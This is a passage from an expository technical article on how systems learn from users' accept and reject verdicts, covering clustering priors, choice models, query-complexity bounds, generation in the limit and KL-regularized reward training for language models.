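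TINDER has no such procedure. When a distribution is pooled from several experts, O'Hagan suggests asking whose distribution it is, and the question is awkward here too. The analyst contributes a single "reject", and Srivastava and colleagues the starting prior, the mutual information and β, so it is hard to regard the result as a belief the analyst held.

### Rejections as data

The evidence reading needs a formula for the probability that a user rejects what they see. TINDER already has a suitable one for complete rejections. Mutual information is never negative, so exp(−β*f*) always lies between 0 and 1, and it can serve as a probability:

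P(reject the clustering θₛ | the user wants θ) = exp{−β f(θ, θₛ)}

Its shape is sensible. If the clustering on the screen has nothing in common with the one the user wants, *f* is 0 and the user certainly rejects it. A rejection becomes less likely as the two have more in common.

In the four-clump example with β = 10, a user who wants the split by spending rejects the split by age with probability 1, while a user who wants the split by age rejects it with probability 1/1024. The rejection therefore favours spending by 1,024 to 1, as it did when TINDER put the same factor in the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so moving a factor from one to the other leaves the posterior unchanged.

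The evidence reading also removes the problem of timing. The full product is now:

p(θ) · p(data | θ) · P(rejection | θ, data)

The last term may depend on the data as much as it likes, because the user looked at the data before giving the verdict.

Statisticians often build priors in this way. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) does so for the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model component lifetimes. It starts with a prior that represents ignorance and treats the expert's opinion as a sample of imaginary lifetimes. The posterior from this "virtual" sample becomes the prior for the real analysis. Further independent experts add virtual data through Bayes' rule, much as each round of TINDER adds a factor.

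Mikkola and colleagues describe a more general version, which they call the supra-Bayesian approach. The usual approach to elicitation fits a convenient distribution to the expert's answers and smooths over any inconsistencies. A supra-Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior about what the expert believes and updates it using an "elicitation likelihood", the probability of each answer given each possible belief, which allows for mistakes in the expert's answers. The analyst's posterior is the expert's elicited prior, so the elicitation and evidence readings are equivalent.

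However, the evidence reading is a claim about how people behave, and it looks absurd at the β of 1,000 that Srivastava and colleagues used for their photographs. Two unrelated groupings of 10,000 items into ten groups have a mutual information of about 0.004 by chance. Under the formula, a user shown a grouping unrelated to the one they wanted would therefore reject it only about 2% of the time.

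β in TINDER has to grow with the size of the archive, but the chance that a person rejects a bad grouping should not depend on whether the archive holds 1,000 photographs or 10,000.

Rescaling the objective is a good reply to this, although it changes what the model means. TINDER looks only for the best θ, and with a flat starting prior, multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which θ is best. Dividing by 1,000 gives a penalty with β equal to 1 and each photograph a thousandth of its previous weight, so all 10,000 together count as much as ten did before. This makes the imagined user much more believable. With ten equal and clearly separated groups, they reject an unrelated grouping more than 99% of the time and the exact grouping they want 10% of the time.

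Giving the photographs so little weight is also reasonable, because they are not direct evidence of what the user wants. A good fit makes a grouping only somewhat more likely to be useful, so the fit should act as a mild prior over the user's possible targets. The formula is still crude, because with only two equal groups and β at 1, the same user would reject the perfect answer half the time. But under the evidence reading, researchers could at least measure β by giving people a known target, showing them groupings at various distances from it, and counting the rejections.

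### Rejections as instructions

On the constraint reading, the user asks for the best-fitting clustering that is not too similar to those they have rejected, and the penalty is a standard way to solve that kind of problem. This reading requires no claim about the user's psychology. It also suits the way Srivastava and colleagues chose β better than the other two readings do.

Sometimes a rejection is just an instruction. An analyst who is browsing may reject a good clustering to see what else there is, and a magazine editor may reject a photograph because a competitor used it last month. It would be a mistake to treat the editor's rejection as evidence against photographs of that kind, but reading it as "not this one" is correct whatever the reason.

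The constraint reading provides no way to handle mistakes. If the editor rejects a photograph by accident and later accepts an almost identical one, the reading gives no principle for deciding how much each verdict should count. It also can't represent how sure the system is about what the user wants, and it gives no reason to apply old rejections to a new archive. TINDER's penalty is soft, so a grouping that fits the data extremely well can come back despite a rejection. That helps when the rejection was a mistake, but a grouping's fit to the data is unrelated to whether the rejection was accidental.

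The constraint reading is probably the best description of what TINDER does, and it suits a user who has not yet settled on a criterion. The evidence reading is more useful for a user who has, because it rests on an explicit assumption about behaviour that people can test and correct. The elicitation reading adds little to the evidence reading unless the user also expects what they want.

### What silence means

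TINDER ignores groups on which the user gives no opinion. This makes sense under the elicitation reading, because the user has revealed nothing about those groups, and under the constraint reading, because the user has asked for nothing. Under the evidence reading, it is inconsistent with the rest of the method.

To see why, take the archive with equal groups of portraits, landscapes and street scenes. The factor for rejecting the street scenes is exp(−β · share), where the share measures how well the new labels still identify the old group. The factor for accepting them is exp(+β · share), which is usually above 1 and so can't be a probability. However, the share of a group with a third of the archive can't exceed ⅓ ln 3, or about 0.37, so the factor has a maximum. Dividing by that maximum brings the factor to 1 or less, and doesn't change the posterior because the maximum is a constant.

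The probabilities of accepting and rejecting must also leave room for silence. If we multiply both by 0.9, they become:

P(reject) = 0.9 · exp(−β · share)

P(accept) = 0.9 · exp(−β · (⅓ ln 3 − share))

Whatever remains is the probability of no opinion. At β = 10 this gives the following results for the group of street scenes.

| Where the editor wants the street scenes | Share | Accept | Reject | No opinion |
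|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one group | 0.37 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Mixed evenly with landscapes in two groups | 0.14 | 9% | 23% | 68% |
| Spread evenly over all three groups | 0 | 2% | 90% | 8% |

When an editor says nothing, the odds that they want the mixed arrangement rather than either one of the others therefore rise by a factor of about nine from the system's earlier estimate. This makes sense because people often hesitate over something that is half right, but TINDER discards the information in that silence.

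Changing the numbers does not solve the problem. As the share rises, the probability of accepting grows exponentially and the probability of rejecting shrinks exponentially, so their sum can't stay the same, and the probability of silence must vary with what the user wants.

Silence could of course have a duller explanation. Perhaps the editor judged the groups at the top of the screen and never scrolled down. If the groups they skipped have nothing to do with what they want, the system is right to ignore the silence. But then the editor either accepts or rejects every group they do look at, so those two probabilities must add up to 1:

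P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp{β · (2 · share − ⅓ ln 3)})

These are no longer TINDER's factors. A designer who wants to treat verdicts as evidence can keep the exponential factors and learn from silence, or ignore silence and use this formula. Recording which groups the user looked at and adding a separate "not sure" button would help.

### Rejected compared with what?

The last formula comes from weighing one option against another. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that many kinds of feedback have this form. They write about a robot that learns a *reward function*, which gives a score *r* to each path the robot could take. In their view, a person giving feedback is choosing from a set of options and tends to choose one that leads to a higher score.

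The options a person has form the *choice set*, even if no screen displays them. Someone who presses a robot's off button could also have done nothing, so the choice set has two members. A button press has no score of its own, so the system also needs a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to a path for the robot. Pressing the button maps to the robot stopping and staying where it is. Doing nothing maps to the path the robot was about to follow. Someone who presses the button therefore probably preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

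The probability that the person chooses option *c* is:

P(*c* | *r*) = exp{λ · r(ψ(*c*))} / Σ exp{λ · r(ψ(*c′*))}

The sum runs over every option *c′* in the choice set. This is the *Boltzmann* formula, which economists and psychologists also use to model choice. λ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and when λ is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest score. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough. They assume that the person's choices fall short of the best score by some fixed amount on average, and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger shortfall gives a smaller λ.

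When λ is very large, each choice rules out any reward function that scores the rejected option above the chosen one. The choice is still a constraint, as in the constraint reading of TINDER, but it now applies to the criterion, and the result can carry over to new outputs.

Accepting and rejecting are closest to what Jeon and colleagues call reward and punishment. They cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore map reward to the path the robot took and punishment to the path the person expected.

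| Feedback | Options | What the choice compares |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping now, against continuing |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or punish | The robot's path, against the path the person expected |
| Comparison | Choose one of two paths | The two paths |

Users judge an output against an alternative, called the *baseline*. A magazine editor choosing a cover photograph on the evening of the deadline may compare it with a blank cover. On an ordinary morning, with thousands of photographs left, the editor is more likely to compare it with the sort of photograph they hope to find next. The system usually receives the same click in both cases.

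The meaning of the click depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the system again starts with calm (A) and a face (B) at 50% each. The photograph of the market would score 1 under A and 4 under B, and the editor rejects it. With λ at 1, the results for each baseline are as follows.

| Baseline | P(reject) under A | P(reject) under B | Probability of A after the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank cover, scoring 0 | 27% | 2% | 94% |
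| The photograph the editor expected, scoring 5 | 98% | 73% | 57% |

An editor whose only alternative is a blank cover would accept almost any decent photograph, so a rejection is strong evidence that the photograph scores badly. An editor with high expectations rejects most photographs under either criterion, so a rejection is weak evidence. An acceptance is stronger evidence when expectations are high. If the editor expected a 5 and accepted the market photograph, the probability of B would rise to 94%, compared with only 57% if the alternative were a blank cover.

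The meaning of a rejection also depends on what else the user could have done. Jeon and colleagues point out that when people can choose between kinds of feedback, their choice is itself evidence. If someone switches the robot off when they could have corrected it, switching it off was probably the more appropriate response. Similarly, if the editor could crop a photograph or ask for similar ones but rejects it instead, the photograph was probably not close to what they wanted.

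If a rejection means "worse than I expected", a user can accept an output early on and reject the same output later without changing their criterion. Suppose a photograph scores 4. In the first round, the editor has seen mostly poor photographs and expects a 3, so they accept it with probability 73%. After the system's suggestions have improved for several rounds, the editor expects a 6, and the probability falls to 12% even though the photograph's score hasn't changed.

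A system that assumes a fixed baseline will misread this, and may infer that the editor is unreliable or now likes photographs of this kind less. A higher baseline looks very much like criteria drift, in which the criterion itself changes. One way to tell the two apart is to show the editor two photographs from the early rounds and ask which is better. A higher baseline affects both photographs equally, so their order should stay the same, whereas a change in the criterion may well reverse it.

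Jeon and colleagues warn that when the choice set is unstated, the system may assume the wrong one and learn a worse reward function. Most accept-or-reject interfaces carry this risk. A designer can reduce it by stating the alternative, for example by asking "Is this better than your current favourite?" instead of offering only "reject".

### When the true criterion is not on the list

Getting the baseline right doesn't help if the system's prior leaves out the user's true criterion. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the possibilities in the prior, so an omitted criterion stays at zero whatever the user accepts or rejects. Statisticians call such a prior *misspecified*.

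Suppose the editor wants warm colours, but the system considers only whether they want calm scenes (A) or faces (B). Half the photographs it shows are busy scenes with a face, and half are calm scenes without one. Under A, the editor would reject busy scenes with probability 0.9 and calm scenes with probability 0.3. Under B, these probabilities are swapped. As before, each rejected busy scene triples the odds of A, and each rejected calm scene divides them by three. Each accepted calm scene multiplies the odds of A by seven, and each accepted busy scene divides them by seven.

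The archive has plenty of sunsets, so warm colours are more common among the calm scenes. Of the first ten busy scenes the editor rejects nine, and of the first ten calm scenes, seven. The odds of A are now:

(3⁹ / 7) · (7³ / 3⁷) = 3² · 7² = 441 to 1

The system assigns a 99.8% probability to the editor wanting a calm cover, although calmness plays no part in the editor's choices. Much of that probability comes from rejections of busy scenes, but the editor would have rejected those pictures for their colours even if they had been calm.

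The system now shows 20 calm scenes. It predicts about six rejections and gets 14. If the editor wanted calm, the chance of at least 14 would be roughly one in 4,000. Yet the odds of A only fall to about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%, because Bayes' rule compares A with B, and B also predicted the verdicts poorly. A likelihood that allows for mistakes can make this poor fit even harder to notice, because it attributes unexpected verdicts to user error.

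The result can be just as bad when the evidence favours neither candidate. Suppose warm colours are equally common in both kinds of picture and the editor rejects 80% of each. These verdicts give the system no good reason to move away from 50% for A and B, but its odds wander, and they tend to wander further as verdicts accumulate. After 100 verdicts, there is about a 70% chance that the system assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two criteria.

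TINDER can have the same problem because its model assumes a fixed number of groups of a particular shape. An analyst who wants groups the model can't form may reject one clustering after another, and TINDER will keep returning the best of those that remain. The analyst can't tell whether it will ever return the right one.

A partial safeguard is to add a candidate that stands for "something else". In the editor example, this could be a criterion that gives every photograph an 80% chance of rejection. Even if it started with a probability of 1%, it would be about 150 times as probable as A after the 40 verdicts on busy and calm scenes. This wouldn't show that the editor wanted warm colours, but it would give the system a reason to stop showing calm pictures and look for a new candidate.

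## How many verdicts are needed

Even when the user's criterion is on the system's list, finding it may take ten verdicts or a thousand. The simplest case is a user who never makes a mistake and whose criterion stays the same. Each verdict then rules out every criterion inconsistent with it, so the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are all 1 or 0. The remaining criteria form the *candidate set*, which learning theorists call the version space.

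### Halving the candidate set

A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Ten verdicts can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 criteria. In general, a system needs at least log₂ N verdicts in the worst case to tell N criteria apart.

Sometimes ten verdicts are also enough. Suppose the magazine editor accepts any photograph whose brightness meets some threshold, and brightness is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The system shows a photograph with brightness 512. If the editor accepts it, the threshold is 512 or lower, and if the editor rejects it, the threshold is 513 or higher. Either way, 512 of the 1,024 possible thresholds remain. The next verdict halves them again, and after ten verdicts only one is left.

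Now suppose the editor wants one exact combination of ten yes/no features, such as a face, a plain background and a warm light, and rejects everything else. There are again 1,024 candidates, but each photograph matches only one of them, so a rejection rules out only that one. The system may need 1,023 rejections to be sure of the answer. If all the combinations are equally likely, it needs about 512 verdicts on average. The first verdict carries only about 0.011 bits, because the system could already be almost certain it would be a rejection.

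The two lists are the same length, but the brightness list needs fewer verdicts because the system can always find a photograph that meets half of the remaining criteria. No such photograph exists for the list of exact combinations, so choosing photographs more cleverly would not help.

### Judging one output or a whole hypothesis

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) distinguishes several kinds of question that a learning system can ask. In a *membership query*, the system asks whether one particular output is acceptable. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a complete hypothesis about the criterion is exactly right. If the hypothesis is wrong, the user also gives a *counterexample*, an output that the hypothesis misclassifies. In the restricted version, the user only answers yes or no.

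Angluin's example is a system learning which poker hands beat which. In a membership query, the system might ask whether a certain hand with a pair of twos beats a certain hand with a pair of jacks. In an equivalence query, it might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The pair of twos is a counterexample, because it loses to the pair of jacks.

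An editor who accepts or rejects a photograph answers a membership query. An analyst who accepts or rejects a whole clustering in TINDER answers something close to a restricted equivalence query, although the analyst may accept a useful clustering that isn't exactly right.

Angluin proved a lower bound for users who only say yes or no. Suppose the list contains N criteria, and the set of outputs that satisfy both criteria in a pair is the same for every pair. This set may be empty. A system that uses membership queries and restricted equivalence queries then needs at least N − 1 queries in the worst case.

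In the proof, the user puts off choosing a criterion for as long as possible. If the system asks about an output that all N criteria accept, the user says yes, which removes nothing. If it asks about any other output, the user says no, which removes at most one criterion because at most one accepts that output. If it asks whether a whole hypothesis is right, the user says no, which removes at most that hypothesis. Every answer is true under all the criteria that remain, so the system cannot be sure until only one is left. The exact combinations fit this pattern, since no photograph satisfies two of them.

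With counterexamples, the system needs at most log₂ N queries, however the N candidates overlap. It can propose a "majority vote" hypothesis, which accepts an output whenever more than half of the remaining candidates would accept it. Any counterexample is an output on which the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half of the remaining candidates.

With the exact combinations, the system needs just one verdict. No photograph is acceptable under more than half of the 1,024 candidates, so the majority hypothesis is that the editor will reject everything. The only possible correction is a photograph with the right combination, which singles out one candidate among 1,024 and so gives the system ten bits at once. A plain "no" to the same hypothesis would give it none, because every candidate already implies that the editor will accept something.

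This works only if the system may propose that the editor will reject everything. If it has to propose one of the exact combinations, the editor can reject the proposal and give the proposed photograph as the counterexample, so the system may again need 1,023 rejections. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, shows that a more general form of the problem affects much richer lists, such as those of finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Even with counterexamples, no system can always identify an automaton from a reasonable number of equivalence queries of reasonable size alone. Membership queries alone also fail, because an automaton may accept only a secret password. A system that uses both kinds of query can identify automata efficiently, which is a good reason to let people add an occasional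 example to their verdicts.

People are bad at checking whole hypotheses, and Angluin doubts that an expert would answer equivalence queries correctly. She suggests instead showing the expert a random sample of outputs and comparing the verdicts with the hypothesis's predictions. If the hypothesis is wrong about more than 5% of outputs, it has less than a 1% chance of matching 90 verdicts in a row, since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099.

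A hypothesis that passes this test is probably approximately correct, but it may still be useless for finding a cover. If all the combinations are equally common, the hypothesis that the editor will reject everything is correct for 1,023 of every 1,024 photographs. It has about a 92% chance of matching all 90 random verdicts, but the system could not use it to find a photograph to print.

### Users who point to a mistake

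A counterexample can be a single wrong detail. Suppose the editor who wants an exact combination rejects each photograph and points to one wrong feature. The system changes that feature, keeps the change and shows another photograph, so it needs at most ten rejections instead of 1,023.

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) gives a general account of this kind of feedback. The system proposes a classifier, a ranking or a clustering, and the user either accepts it or suggests a correction. The system uses the correction to rule out candidates but doesn't have to adopt it, and its next proposal may look quite different.

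Their bounds depend on one assumption about a graph that has a point for every possible proposal and a link from each proposal to every corrected version the user could suggest. The links may have different lengths. The assumption is that any correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the current proposal to the user's target. The user does not need to know about the graph, but the designer has to find one that fits the feedback.

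If the links work in both directions, the system can propose the version with the smallest total distance to all the candidates, and any correction will then leave at most half of them. If a correction left more than half, the corrected version would be closer to each remaining candidate by the length of the link, and farther from each of the others by at most that length. Its total distance would therefore be smaller, which is impossible because the system had already picked the smallest. The system therefore needs at most log₂ N rounds.

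For example, the editor might want to rank ten shortlisted photographs, which have 3,628,800 possible orders. In each round the system shows a complete order, and the editor points to two neighbours that are the wrong way round. A system that only swaps those two each time may need 45 corrections, whereas one that chooses its proposals well needs at most 21. The gap widens for longer lists, because the number of corrections grows roughly with *n*² for swapping and with *n* log *n* for the better method.

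This assumption can be hard to satisfy. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that no graph gives a useful bound if the editor may point to any two photographs in the wrong order, not just neighbours. A different algorithm can still learn the ranking in about *n* log *n* rounds if the editor makes no mistakes.

For clustering, the user can ask the system to merge two groups or to split one, without saying how to split it. If any grouping is possible, the framework is no better than starting with every item on its own and merging groups as the user asks. It does much better if the system knows there are *k* groups and has a list of M possible groups. It then needs at most about *k* log₂ M rounds, which is about 200 for ten groups and a list of a million.

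Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe also allow for mistakes. Each response is correct with some probability *p* above one half, and otherwise it can be anything, even deliberately misleading. The system can no longer discard a candidate after one response. Instead it multiplies the weight of each candidate that fits the response by *p* and the weight of the others by 1 − *p*, which is Bayes' rule with an even prior. The expected number of rounds is then about:

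log₂ N / (1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H(*p*) measures how much uncertainty the mistakes add to each response. It is 0 when every response is correct and approaches 1 as *p* falls towards one half.

| Correct responses | Rounds for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 75% | 53 |
| 60% | 344 |

These figures leave out some smaller terms, which may matter for a list this short. They also assume that mistakes are independent. In its last stage, the algorithm shows the same few proposals repeatedly and goes by the majority response. This can correct random slips, but an editor who has misjudged a ranking once will probably misjudge it the same way again.

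Mistakes do more damage when they come at the worst possible moments. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) considers a user who may make up to *k* false corrections while a system learns to rank *n* items. Any system that can only propose rankings then needs at least on the order of *nk* + *n* log *n* rounds. Each extra false correction can therefore add a number of rounds proportional to the length of the list.

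### Producing good outputs without learning the criterion

The editor needs a good cover, not an exact account of their own taste. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies this more modest goal for generative models, which produce each possible output with a certain probability.

The system has a supply of valid examples and an *invalidity oracle*, which it can query to find out whether any output is invalid. The oracle could be a person or a program. For example, the compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting language, can check whether a mathematical formula is well formed.

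Examples alone may not be enough. Hanneke and colleagues mention an old type of language model that chooses each word based only on the previous two. One fitted to the *Wall Street Journal* produced a sentence containing "interest stores as Mexico". Such a model can fit the examples well, but the examples do not show which of its own sentences are nonsense.

The system must meet two requirements. First, at most a small share ε₂ of its outputs may be invalid. Second, its loss, which measures how poorly it covers the examples, may be at most ε₁ higher than the lowest loss among models in a given family that never produce an invalid output. Without the second requirement, the system could repeat a single valid example forever.

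Hanneke and colleagues show that meeting both can take an exponential number of queries if the learner is *proper*, meaning that its final model must belong to the given family. Their proof uses a secret set, much like the exact combination, that contains a third of *d* possible features. Each output has some of the *d* features, and it is valid if it has fewer than *d*/6 of them or if all its features are in the secret set. Each model in the family allows certain features and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one.

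Every example has exactly one feature, and all the features are equally common, so the examples give no information about the secret set. The best valid model allows exactly the secret features. A model that allows fewer features covers too few examples, and one that covers as many examples as the best model but allows a wrong feature produces invalid outputs more than a quarter of the time. A proper learner must therefore find the secret set.

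The oracle is little help. Outputs with fewer than *d*/6 features are always valid, and those with more than *d*/3 are always invalid. Between these limits, an output is valid only if all its features are secret. Hanneke and colleagues show that one can choose e^(*d*/216) possible secret sets so that any two share fewer than *d*/6 features. An output between the limits therefore fits at most one of these sets, so each query rules out at most one. The number of sets grows exponentially with *d*, but slowly at first, and reaches a million at about 3,000 features.

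An *improper* learner, which may use a model from outside the family, can avoid the search. Suppose every model in the family shows the same photograph half the time, one the editor is known to like, and the rest of the time shows a second photograph that is different for each model. The editor would accept only one of these second photographs, and a proper learner has to find it among perhaps millions. If the examples contain only the known photograph, an improper learner can show it every time, which is valid and covers all the examples.

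The general method for improper learners works as follows:

1. Among the models that cannot produce any output already known to be invalid, choose the one that fits the examples best.
2. Draw a batch of outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one.
3. If they are all valid, use the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and return to step 1.

This could go on for a very long time, so the system stops after R rounds and combines the models it has tried. It picks one of them at random and keeps an output only if some later model could also have produced it. It replaces any other output with one already known to be valid. The later models had to avoid every output already found to be invalid. If one of them still shared many invalid outputs with the chosen model, the earlier batch would probably have revealed this, so most of the outputs that pass the filter are valid.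 The filter loses little coverage, because it removes an example only if the chosen model was the last one able to produce it. For any given example, the chance of that is at most 1 in R.

The number of queries grows in proportion to M² log|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂), where M is the largest possible loss and |Q| is the number of models in the family. This is polynomial, which is far better than exponential. With 1,024 models, M equal to 1 and both tolerances (ε₁ and ε₂) at 10%, the formula gives about 7,000 queries before any constant factor. With the constants used in the proof, the limit is about 15 million, which is feasible for a compiler but not for a human editor.

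Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, found conditions under which a system needs far fewer queries to learn to produce valid outputs. It may need none if the family contains the true distribution of the examples and the system measures fit by log-loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something that occurs. A model that often produces invalid outputs gives probability to things that never appear among the examples, which leaves less for the things that do. With enough examples, it therefore fits noticeably worse than the true distribution.

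Fewer queries are also needed if the rule for validity is simple. Rittler and Chaudhuri measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, D, which is the largest number of outputs that the possible rules can accept and reject in every combination. Their system fits a model to the examples, queries the validity of a sample of its outputs, learns a rule from the answers and filters the model's outputs with that rule. It needs roughly D/ε₂ queries, as long as models that fit the examples well produce a reasonable share of valid outputs.

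That condition matters because the bound is inversely proportional to the share of valid outputs that the model produces before filtering. The bound can therefore differ greatly between two sets of rules that are equally simple by VC dimension. The brightness thresholds and the exact combinations both have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the darker of two photographs and rejects the brighter, and no exact-combination rule accepts two different combinations. If only one photograph in 1,024 is valid, the bound is at least a thousand times higher than if nearly all were. Filtering is a good way to improve a system that is already fairly good, but it cannot find an acceptable output that the system almost never produces.

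### Generating correctly without being able to prove it

The difference between producing good outputs and knowing the criterion is even sharper in *language generation in the limit*, a model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" is any infinite set of acceptable outputs. The system has a list of possible languages and receives acceptable outputs one at a time, with every acceptable output eventually appearing. It *generates* in the limit if, after some point, everything it produces is new and acceptable. It *identifies* the language if it eventually settles on the right entry in the list.

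An editor might accept either all the photographs in an endless numbered archive or all but one. A system can eventually generate only acceptable photographs by always choosing a higher number than any it has seen or used, because it will pass the exception if there is one. But it cannot reliably identify the editor's criterion from examples alone. If photograph 7 has not appeared yet, it may be the exception or it may appear later.

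The same contrast holds much more widely. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* that generation is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Identification, however, is impossible for most infinite lists.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, added feedback to the model, partly to represent training on human feedback. At each step, the system can ask whether an output of its choice is acceptable. Bai and colleagues show that, with this feedback, the system can identify a language from any countable list. In the archive, the system can ask about each photograph in turn and assume there is no exception until the editor rejects one.

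Bai and colleagues also found that a finite number of queries does not increase what a system can eventually generate. Instead of asking the user, the system can assume that the answer to each query is "no" and change it to "yes" if the output later appears among the examples, so that eventually all the assumed answers are right.

A person's verdicts may still be useful even though there are only finitely many of them. The argument requires a stream of examples that eventually includes every acceptable output, which nobody has for an editor's taste, and it doesn't account for how long the system takes. The examples also have to be reliable, since Bai and colleagues show that for some lists a single wrong example makes generation impossible.

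Even a system that generates correctly may not be able to tell when it has started doing so. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers two stronger goals. Generation is *stable* if the system eventually settles permanently on one infinite set of acceptable outputs. It is *certifiable* if the system can also establish from the evidence so far that every output in its set is acceptable. This requires the set to be acceptable under every candidate that fits that evidence.

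In the archive, a system without queries cannot always settle on one set. Any infinite set it chooses contains photographs it has not seen. If one of them stays missing long enough, the system has to remove it from the set in case it is the exception. That photograph may then appear after all, and the same can happen with another one, without end.

With queries, the system can settle on one set of outputs. It offers the whole archive until the editor rejects a photograph, then offers everything except that photograph. Mansouri and colleagues prove more generally that if a system with queries can eventually generate only correct sets of outputs from a given list, then some system with queries can also settle on one correct set.

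Certification is harder. If the archive has an exception, the system will eventually ask about it, and that single rejection proves that everything else is acceptable. But if the editor likes every photograph, no finite number of acceptances can rule out an exception among the rest, so the system can never prove that the set it has offered from the beginning is right. Mansouri and colleagues show that this can happen even with a list from which a system could identify the language without any queries.

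### What the bounds mean for a person giving verdicts

Real editors are usually more tolerant than the one who wants an exact combination. Suppose an editor accepts any photograph that matches at least eight of the ten features. Of the 1,024 combinations, 56 are then acceptable. If all the combinations are equally common, the system will find an acceptable photograph after about 18 random attempts on average, compared with about 512 for an exact match.

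The system can then learn the whole combination quickly. Starting from the accepted photograph, it changes one feature at a time and keeps each change until the editor rejects the result. The last accepted photograph must match exactly eight features. The system then changes each of that photograph's other features separately. A feature was right if the editor rejects the change, and wrong if the editor accepts it. This takes at most 14 further verdicts. Angluin's lower bound does not apply here, because many of the criteria now accept the same photographs in different combinations.

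If the editor is strict, it is better to ask for a past cover they liked than to keep collecting rejections. That example rules out the hypothesis that they will reject everything, and the editor can provide it even if they can't explain what was good about it.

Low counts, such as ten verdicts for 1,024 thresholds, are harder to achieve in practice than they look because the system must have the right output to show. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where it may be difficult to create a realistic image with exactly the features needed for the query. An archive may have a photograph with a brightness of 512, but the editor may reject it for its subject or composition. The bounds also count only queries, and finding the best proposal can take a great deal of computation when there are millions of candidates.

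Certification is impossible, but few people need every possible output to be acceptable. Hanneke and colleagues point out that one can test a finished model by drawing outputs from it and asking whether each is acceptable. By the earlier arithmetic, 90 acceptances in a row give 99% confidence that fewer than 5% of the model's outputs are unacceptable. That is good enough for choosing covers, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, but not for a task in which one bad output in a thousand would do serious harm. The test also assumes that the editor applies the same criterion from the first photograph to the last.

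## Training language models on accept and reject labels

In the earlier examples, the editor's system had a list of possible criteria and changed their probabilities after each verdict. A language model can learn from verdicts without such a list, because it assigns a probability to every text it could write in reply to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities directly.

The chance that the user accepts an output connects the two kinds of update. In the first example with calm (A) and a face (B), one rejection of a busy picture raised the probability of A from 50% to 75% and lowered the chance that the editor accepts the next such picture from 40% to 25%. A system that only has to produce good outputs can use this chance alone, without inferring which criterion determines it.

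### Conditioning on acceptance

Suppose the editor now asks a language model for a headline, and the model can write only a plain summary, a pun or a question. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model writes headline x. If we look only at the headlines that the editor accepts, Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

p(x | accept) = p₀(x) · P(accept | x) / Σ p₀(x′) · P(accept | x′)

| Headline | Original probability | Chance of acceptance | Product | Probability given acceptance |
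|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Pun | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, so the editor accepts 30% of the original model's headlines. The editor would accept 54% of the headlines from a model with the new probabilities. The pun is now the most likely headline, even though the editor accepts a larger share of questions, because the original model wrote three times as many puns as questions.

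The system can produce headlines with these probabilities without any training, by drawing from the original model until the editor accepts one. This takes 3.3 attempts on average, but the editor has to judge every attempt. Training is meant to produce the same distribution without asking the editor again, so it needs some way to estimate how the editor would judge headlines they have never seen.

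### Reward training as approximate conditioning

The usual way to train a language model on accept and reject labels is to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly a person would rate an output, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high rewards. If this training maximizes only reward, the best possible language model writes the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward model is perfect.

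Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution p and the original p₀:

J(p) = average reward − β · KL(p, p₀)

Here a larger weight β gives the verdicts less influence, whereas a larger β in TINDER's prior gives them more.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the distribution with the highest J has the form of a posterior:

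p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can rewrite J as β log Z − β · KL(p, p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is highest when p equals p\*.

If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of acceptance and β is 1, then exp(r(x)/β) equals P(accept | x), and p\* is the distribution in the last column of the table. Other values of β raise the chance of acceptance to the power 1/β. For example, at β = ½, p\* is the distribution we would get by keeping only headlines that the editor accepts on two independent occasions.

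| β | Plain summary | Pun | Question | Headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| ½ | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

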